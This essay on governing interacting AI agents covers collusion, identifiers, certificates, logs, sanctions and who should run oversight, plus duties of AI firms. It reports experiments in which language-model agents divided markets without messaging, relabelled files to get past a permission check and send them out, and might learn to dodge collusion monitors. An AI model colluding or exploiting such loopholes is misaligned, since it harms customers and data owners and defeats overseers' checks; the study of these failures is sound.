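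Businesses have long dealt with each other through employees, under contract and competition law. Agents strain these arrangements partly because they act faster than people can check. Reading the roughly 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident, at one a minute, would take a person about 29 working weeks.

Agents that pass their tests individually can still cause problems together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Agents that do exactly what their owners want can still clash if their owners want different things. Small errors can also build up. Suppose 50 agents work on a job in turn, each with an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake. Each agent would do well in its own test, but the finished job has about a 39% chance of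 containing at least one mistake.

### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. For example, two self-driving cars both try to let an ambulance through, but one pulls over to the left and the other to the right, and together they block the road.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The irrigation agents of several farms might each pump water early because the others may do so, until the shared well runs dry.
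- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as the two purchasing agents did.

Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations as a real case of possible collusion. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Stephanie Assad and other economists estimated that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted such software. They had to infer from price changes which stations used it, so the evidence is indirect. But the pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

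The three failures need different amounts of enforcement. Once drivers agree on which side to pull over, hardly anyone gains by doing the opposite. Farms that share a well need a limit on pumping and a way to catch those that exceed it. Collusion is the hardest for participants to prevent because they benefit from it, so someone else has to look for it.

### Identifiers, certificates and logs

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents that would shape how agents deal with others. They compare these systems to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer in a different way from driving lessons.

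An identifier would link an agent to a person or company that is responsible for it, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Somebody would check the owner's identity and attach it to the agent or to its actions. With identifiers, a competition authority that suspected the timber deal would have known whose records to demand, though the identifiers would not have exposed the deal.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to identify an agent's owner afterwards, without registering every agent in advance. An authority places a distinctive piece of text (a canary) where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent then searches its records for that text. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade them, and the paper proposes sturdier ones, based on meaning, for owners who try to evade detection. The method needs a supplier with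 records to search, so it would not work for a furniture maker that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

A certificate is a checked claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. The certifier can withdraw it if the claim stops being true. The sawmill could have sold only to agents certified not to discuss prices with rival buyers. The certificate would have to cover the agent as retrained by the furniture maker, since a test of the original model might no longer apply. But a sawmill with only two large customers might be unable to refuse them.

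Logs would have helped more, because the agents made their agreement in messages that neither furniture maker read. But a firm that keeps the only copy of an embarrassing log can delete it. An outside party would need to hold a copy, or at least a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change.

Chan and colleagues also propose channels through which people and agents can report incidents. If ten sawmills reported that the same two buyers always stopped at the same figure, a competition authority would have a reason to investigate.

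Finally, some systems could reverse an agent's actions. A payment company might cancel a payment, allowing a new sale at a fair price. But by the time anyone discovered the deal, the furniture makers might have turned the timber into tables and the sawmill might have laid off a worker. Chan and colleagues note that being able to undo an action doesn't settle when to do so. Somebody would also have to decide what a fair price was.

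### Making collusion unprofitable

Most of these tools help people respond to a bad deal after agents have made it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, want to remove the reason for making it. They argue that nobody can rely on what an agent has learned to value, so people should change the rules around agents until breaking them no longer pays. In their formula, an agent's payoff under the rules is

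*u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)

Here *a* is what all the agents do, *u*(*a*) is what the agent would gain without the rules, and *S*(*a*) is the sanction for breaking them. If the sanction is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking a rule, no agent benefits from breaking it. This requires somebody to monitor the agents, judge whether they have broken a rule, and impose the sanction.

Monitors will miss some breaches, so *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, adds the chance of detection, *p*. Collusion is no longer profitable when the expected penalty, *pS*, is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding.

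If the deal saves each furniture maker $20,000 a year and the authority catches one such deal in four, the fine would have to be at least $80,000.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose the authority also fines 5% of honest buyers by mistake. Colluding then raises a firm's risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%, so the fine would now have to be $100,000 to deter collusion. A small furniture maker might be unable to pay that, and an honest one might go bankrupt because of a mistake.

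Pierucci and colleagues see a large practical advantage in checking the rules instead of the agents. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, any of which might behave badly together. They reason that someone has to verify the rules only once, and that each additional agent adds only monitoring work. They would also publish the rules in a form regulators can inspect without seeing inside any company's model.

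### Experiments that change only the rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to make of two products. The firms could not send each other messages but could see past prices and sales. They often divided the market when no rules forbade it, with each firm leaving one product largely to the other.

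The researchers compared having no rules with two alternatives. In one, the agents' instructions banned collusion. In the other, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each condition had 90 runs, using three models and three pairs of different models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. With one model, GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher under the written ban than without rules.

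Enforcement changed behaviour, but the threat alone was not enough, since 81 of the 90 enforced runs included at least one sanction. The program also looked for collusion in how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the market became, which are much the same signs the researchers used to measure it. Agents might therefore have learned to avoid those signs while still colluding in other ways. The researchers acknowledge this danger and note that real markets are much more complicated.

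The experiment also shows a limit of message logs, since these firms divided the market without exchanging any messages. If the furniture makers' agents had done the same, an authority would have found no evidence of collusion in their messages and would have had to infer it from prices and quantities.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the POLIS study, which varied the rules for an agent handling a confidential file. The agent could have a colleague do the job or send the file to a better specialist at another organisation. It needed approval to send the file out, unless its own organisation had authorised a cleaned-up version. Using the outside specialist was worth 10 points without approval and 9 with it, while using a colleague was worth between 2 and 10. The study tested four models under six sets of rules, with 384 attempts under each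 set.

| Rules | Forbidden transfers | Jobs completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule and a record of the original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Automatic check of the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Automatic check of the original permission | 0 | 367 |

The agents made no forbidden transfers under two of the sets of rules. Under the detailed written rule, they never tried to make one. The check of the original permission blocked them in all 51 cases where they tried, and in 44 of those cases the agent then finished the job in a permitted way.

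The check of the current label failed because an agent could change a file's label from "forbidden" to "allowed" by relabelling or summarising the file, and then send it out. Abdullah X built this loophole on purpose to see whether models would use it. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 breaches. Certificates for agents could have the same weakness if the agents' owners can alter the record that other people's systems check.

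A detailed written rule worked perfectly in the POLIS study, while a written ban had little effect in the market experiment. Obeying was probably easier in the POLIS study, because an agent could ask for approval and lose only one point, whereas obeying in the market meant giving up extra profit round after round. The POLIS rule also named the tricks it prohibited.

The POLIS results come from small artificial tasks, and in the file experiment only one agent made decisions. Even zero breaches in 384 attempts is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, or nearly 10,000 breaches in a million transfers.

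Alongside the market study, Abdullah X cites *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), an experiment that varied who bears the loss when a group fails. Three agents held unequal shares of 12 units of resources and had to contribute a set amount to a common fund. If they contributed too little, the rule determined who was removed from the game. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven language models and five rules. Changing only the rule changed the average share of agents removed by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

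Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and must contribute 10 in total. The two richer agents could contribute the full amount themselves. But if the rule removes the poorest agent after a failed round, they can contribute nothing at first and let that agent be removed. Under this rule, a poorest agent was removed in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model.

Removing the richest agent instead was not reliably safer. It cut the average share of agents removed from 48% to 9% with Gemini 3 Pro, but raised it from 46% to 58% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

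The wording of the rule also mattered. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent was removed 81% of the time when the text named the poorest as the one to be removed, and 22% of the time when the text left this out but the rule stayed the same. Over three rounds, the figure without naming was 65%, because the agents could work out the rule from who had already been removed.

Chen warns that the game is deliberately simple and that newer models may behave differently. Still, the results cast doubt on whether anyone can verify a set of rules once and then rely on it for all agents. For example, a timber marketplace might suspend its smallest buyers first when its systems are overloaded. That rule might cause no trouble with one model but invite attacks on small firms with another, so the marketplace would have to test it again as its customers changed models.

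### Törnberg's seven principles

Experiments can compare rules, but they cannot settle who should have the authority to make them. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws seven principles from research on human institutions:

- Those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it.
- Authority should follow explicit rules, and people should be able to challenge decisions.
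- Tasks that need different standards, or create conflicting incentives, should be separate.
- Judgments should come from independent sources, since agents built on the same model may share its errors.
- Institutions should reward criticism and correct mistakes.
- People should decide the goals and acceptable risks, while agents may choose how to pursue the goals.
- The rules should change as people learn how well they work.

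Törnberg developed these with scientific research in mind and presents them as ideas to test. Some carry over easily to markets. For instance, a program that watches for collusion should not run on the same model as the agents it watches.

Törnberg also points out that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas anyone can copy or replace an agent. If a marketplace suspends a purchasing agent, its owner could send an identical one under another name. Sanctions must therefore apply to an identifiable person or organisation.

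### Who should operate the system?

Four kinds of organisation could run these shared systems, and each has a different weakness.

| Operator | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model companies | Build identifiers and logs into every agent they host | They would be policing their own customers, and cannot see downloaded models |
| Platforms and payment companies | Turn away agents that lack an identifier | They may profit from conduct they are supposed to stop |
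| Standards bodies | Agree on formats that let rival systems work together | They cannot make anyone use them |
| States | Compel firms, impose fines and hear appeals | Their powers stop at the border, and they could misuse a register of agents |

A company can often start using reversals and human oversight on its own because they help it with its own agents' mistakes, but identifiers work only if other parties recognise them. If agents meet at random and 30% carry a common identifier, both sides have one in only 9% of meetings, compared with 81% of meetings if 90% carry one. Early adopters therefore pay for identifiers that do little at first, which is a good reason for a government or a large platform to require them.

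The web shows that a few private companies can sometimes do this. Browsers warn people about sites that don't use HTTPS, the standard that encrypts a connection and helps confirm which site a visitor has reached. A shop that ignored the standard would scare customers away. Payment companies could have a similar effect by refusing to serve agents without identifiers.

Such power can also trap customers. If each marketplace has its own identifiers and records, a furniture maker with five years of good conduct on one would have to start on another with no record. A small sawmill might have to support three incompatible systems. A common format would let firms take their records with them, but the largest platform has the least reason to want one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite research in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited customers'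 shopping agents, and a platform that profits from such exploitation is a poor choice to investigate it.

Privacy is a reason not to give the whole job to the state. A register linking every agent to its owner, combined with logs of the agents' actions, could reveal which medicines people buy and which political causes they support. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owners' identities and disclose them only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case. An agent could also prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. That proof would be enough for the sawmill to make a sale, and a court could still order the intermediary to disclose the name if something went wrong.

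Whoever runs the system will also make mistakes. If a platform hosts a million agents and wrongly suspends one in 1,000 each month, 1,000 owners could be unable to do business. In the market experiment, the program refused 244 requests for a suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough, and it imposed only 12 suspensions. Real firms would also need a quick way to appeal to someone outside the platform.

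Certifiers need supervision as well. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created false ones for Google and others. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. The browser makers could act quickly because they controlled which certificates their browsers accepted. But the people whose email the attacker may have read had no say in choosing either DigiNotar or the browser makers.

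No single institution is suited to every task, so it makes sense to divide the work. A legislature could require any agent that makes contracts for a business to have a responsible owner and records that the owner cannot secretly alter. It could exempt people whose agents only order dinner. A standards body could write the formats, and platforms and payment companies could turn away agents that don't comply. Public authorities should keep the power to impose serious penalties, and courts should hear appeals, because people have ways to hold them to account that a platform's customers lack.

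Agents can collude in direct messages that no platform carries, or without any messages at all. A competition authority would therefore also have to compare prices across the whole timber market, which private operators could hardly do in the state's place.

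## What must others do while no institution acts?

The division of moral labour lets individuals and firms leave overall outcomes to institutions only if some institution is looking after those outcomes. If no competition authority is comparing timber prices, for example, a furniture maker can't excuse itself by saying that preventing collusion is the authority's job. In December 2026, many of the institutions that safe AI deployment needs were missing, unfinished or voluntary. Philosophers disagree about how much of these institutions' work everyone else must then do.

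### Helping to build what is missing

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions where they exist and, where they don't, to help establish them if the burden isn't too great. People have this duty whether or not they agreed to it. An engineer might help by spending a few evenings answering a legislator's questions. But Rawls doesn't say how much of a burden is too much, or who should go first.

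Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) helps answer who should start. Suppose a swimmer is drowning and it takes four people to launch the rescue boat. The four strangers on the beach are not yet a group that can make decisions, so on Collins's view they have no duty as a group to save the swimmer. No single stranger has that duty either, because none of them can launch the boat alone. But each has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can, for example by shouting to the others and responding if somebody else shouts first. Once formed, the group has a duty to launch the boat.

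The ten hospitals that let their radiologists go were in a similar position. No single hospital could set a minimum for the whole region, but any of them could, with little effort, have sent its staffing figures to the other nine and proposed a meeting. A hospital that did this and got no reply would have done what Collins asks, though the region would still have had nobody to read its scans.

In September, state legislators made a call of this kind to AI companies in a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly. They urged all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The developers would negotiate it together, and third parties would verify compliance. The legislators added that this would not replace government action. The White House Accord followed later that month, but it set no common pace. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity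 scores is a small step of the kind Collins describes, because OpenAI considers the scores commercially sensitive and released them to help establish a shared measure of progress.

### Making up for those who refuse

Suppose ten AI companies should each pay $1 million a year to help volunteer maintainers check for malicious code. Four refuse, which leaves the fund with $6 million instead of $10 million. The other six could fill the gap by paying about $1.67 million each.

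Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that helping others is a shared project, and that those who do their part shouldn't have to sacrifice more because others do nothing. Applied to companies, his view means each of the six owes $1 million, the same as if everyone had paid. Otherwise, a company could avoid its own bill by leaving it to the others.

Critics reply that the victims still need help. A hospital with malicious code in its software is in the same trouble whether the fund ran short because costs rose or because four companies refused to pay. Anja Karnein argues in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that there is a duty to take up the slack. The six companies can fairly complain about the four that refused, but not about the hospital. This seems right when rich companies have to pay another $670,000 each, but it is less convincing if nine companies refuse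 and the tenth, a start-up with $5 million in revenue, faces the whole bill. Rawls's limit on cost would excuse the start-up.

Murphy's argument concerns how much people must do to help others, so it is of limited use to AI developers. A developer whose own model might break into a hospital's computers has to prevent the break-in even if all its rivals are careless, because its own model would be doing the harm and it isn't a bystander deciding how much to give.

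In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009), Nien-hê Hsieh argues from this duty not to harm that multinational companies should promote just institutions in host countries that lack them. For example, a mining company is much more likely to poison a river in a country without pollution inspectors or courts where villagers can sue. The duty not to harm therefore gives the company a reason, apart from generosity, to support inspectors and courts.

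The same reasoning could apply to a frontier developer, whose agents may harm people in countries with no AI rules, and whose own country may have few. A furniture maker would have to do much less, because it can do less damage and has little influence over any legislature. Hsieh also considers the objection that companies should not interfere in a country's politics. New institutions also take years to build, and the mining company must stop poisoning the river in the meantime, even if it has sent a delegation to the capital.

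### A company that slows down alone

Anthropic's recent decisions show what a company can do before a law requires it. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams in the summer, and the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. Axios also reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

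Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The National reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January.

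In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop more capable ones has a larger effect. If it stayed in force while AI took over more of AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts.

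Even these gains depend on what rivals do. If OpenAI is equally close to automating AI research, a delay at Anthropic may only change which company gets there first.

Some rivals might slow down too, because they learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. They can train on the output of American models, copy proven methods and buy training data after its price has fallen. If all American companies held back their models for six more months, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A delay by Anthropic alone would slow Chinese developers much less, because they could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models.

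Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead their unrestrained rivals. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. A company that waits for a comfortable lead before slowing down could have the same problem, since it can always find a reason to get further ahead first.

One company's restraint can do some good even if its rivals show none. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls to 8.7%, and if all five do, it falls to 4.9%. The lone company therefore achieves about a fifth of the reduction that all five could achieve together. Similarly, protecting Anthropic's model weights makes them harder to steal whatever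 OpenAI does. The benefit of restraint would be smaller if it delayed the company's products and drove customers to a more careless company.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay in a personal newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. According to the essay, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. If so, that would make the delay more credible, because false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences. It would also make the November announcement less of a new sacrifice than it appeared. An embedded evaluator could check the dates. Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait is good practice for longer ones.

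### Asking for a law

Several companies have asked for the missing institutions. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments had to play a larger role. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules the same month. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

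Asking for laws is part of what Rawls's duty requires, but a company may ask for a strict law while following a much weaker rule itself, as Anthropic does with its waiting period. Landymore mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if someone else were running OpenAI.

Cohen discussed a similar problem in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). Rich people who favour equality sometimes keep their money because one person's gift would hardly reduce inequality. A frontier developer can't easily use this excuse, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

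A better excuse is that a rule may cost a company more when no other company follows it. Suppose a 60-day wait would cost each company $200 million if they all waited, but would cost a company that waited alone $1.5 billion because its customers would leave. Murphy's principle limits each company's sacrifice to the $200 million it would lose if all of them waited. If the cost rises evenly, a company waiting alone would reach that limit in eight days, so one that waited 14 would be doing more than its share. These figures are invented, and outsiders would need Anthropic's own figures to judge its 14 days this way.

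This excuse doesn't apply to every rule. Amodei's plan would require companies to assess a model's risks before using it internally and to disclose serious incidents. A company can do both without losing months to its rivals, and outsiders benefit even if no other company does the same. So a company that wants such a law has little reason to wait for it.

Lobbying also doesn't excuse a company that has good evidence its model is likely to hurt people. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The promise would be worth more if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

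Some critics doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks had already accused Jack Clark of regulatory capture in 2025, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but argues that a safety-minded company that builds AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it, even when its staff are sincere.

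### Who gets a dangerous model first?

AI companies have also themselves provided hardened targets, one of the background conditions. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 unnamed organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

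By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The project can protect people who have never heard of it, because a fix to a widely used browser helps everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. If software makers fixed 200 flaws a week, 10,000 would take 50 weeks, which is nearly the full 12 months.

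Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with little money, such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers, starting with the United States.

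Both companies chose the recipients themselves. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the security industry and open-source maintainers before the June expansion. It picked organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on any one of most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. If that figure were a strict threshold, it would exclude every purely national system in Denmark, which has about six million people. But losing electricity would be just as bad for a Dane as for an American, and a Danish grid operator that Anthropic turned down would have no obvious place to appeal.

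### Power without accountability

The main objection to letting companies secure public conditions is that it concentrates power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* warned that the restricted release of Mythos would do this. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had ways to break into almost every well-known software project. Keeping such a model at one company also gives thieves more reason to attack it.

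The recipients gain an advantage too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the first partners, so competitors without access had to use weaker models. The companies that grant access also have a financial interest. Glasswing's members were to pay for Mythos Preview after their free use ran out, and Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. A company could therefore favour its best customers without fully realising it.

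Even if Anthropic chose every recipient wisely, the objection would still partly stand, because the Danish grid operator would depend on Anthropic's goodwill. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that private bodies with public power can subject citizens to decisions that nobody authorised those bodies to make.

The best reply is that inaction is also a choice. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone, including attackers, or withheld it and left many old flaws for somebody else's model to find. Either decision would have affected millions of people who had no say. Letting the US government choose the recipients would have made the decision more accountable to Americans, but not to people in other countries, such as Danes.

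This reply justifies Anthropic in acting, as a fire justifies a neighbour in breaking down a door, but it doesn't justify Anthropic in keeping control indefinitely or without scrutiny.

Publicity would make abuse easier to detect. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed, as far as it could disclose them. People also need to know how a company chooses recipients, whom it refuses and why. Publishing every name could lead thieves to a poorly defended water utility that has access to the model, so the company could give the full list to a regulator confidentially.

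A time limit would also help. The case for restricted access weakens once attackers can get similar models elsewhere, which Anthropic expected to happen within a year. A company could promise that its power to choose will end after 12 months unless an outside body extends it. That body might decide the model is still too dangerous to release, but the company would no longer make that decision alone.

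The remaining safeguard is to hand the decision to a public body, which could set the criteria, hear appeals and answer to a legislature. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for this work. In October, it moved the project's members into an expanded programme of its own, with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. A public body would need expert staff and early access to the models, and it may not exist for years unless somebody helps to create it. Anthropic and OpenAI could contribute money and staff time, and promise to accept the body's decisions from a fixed date.
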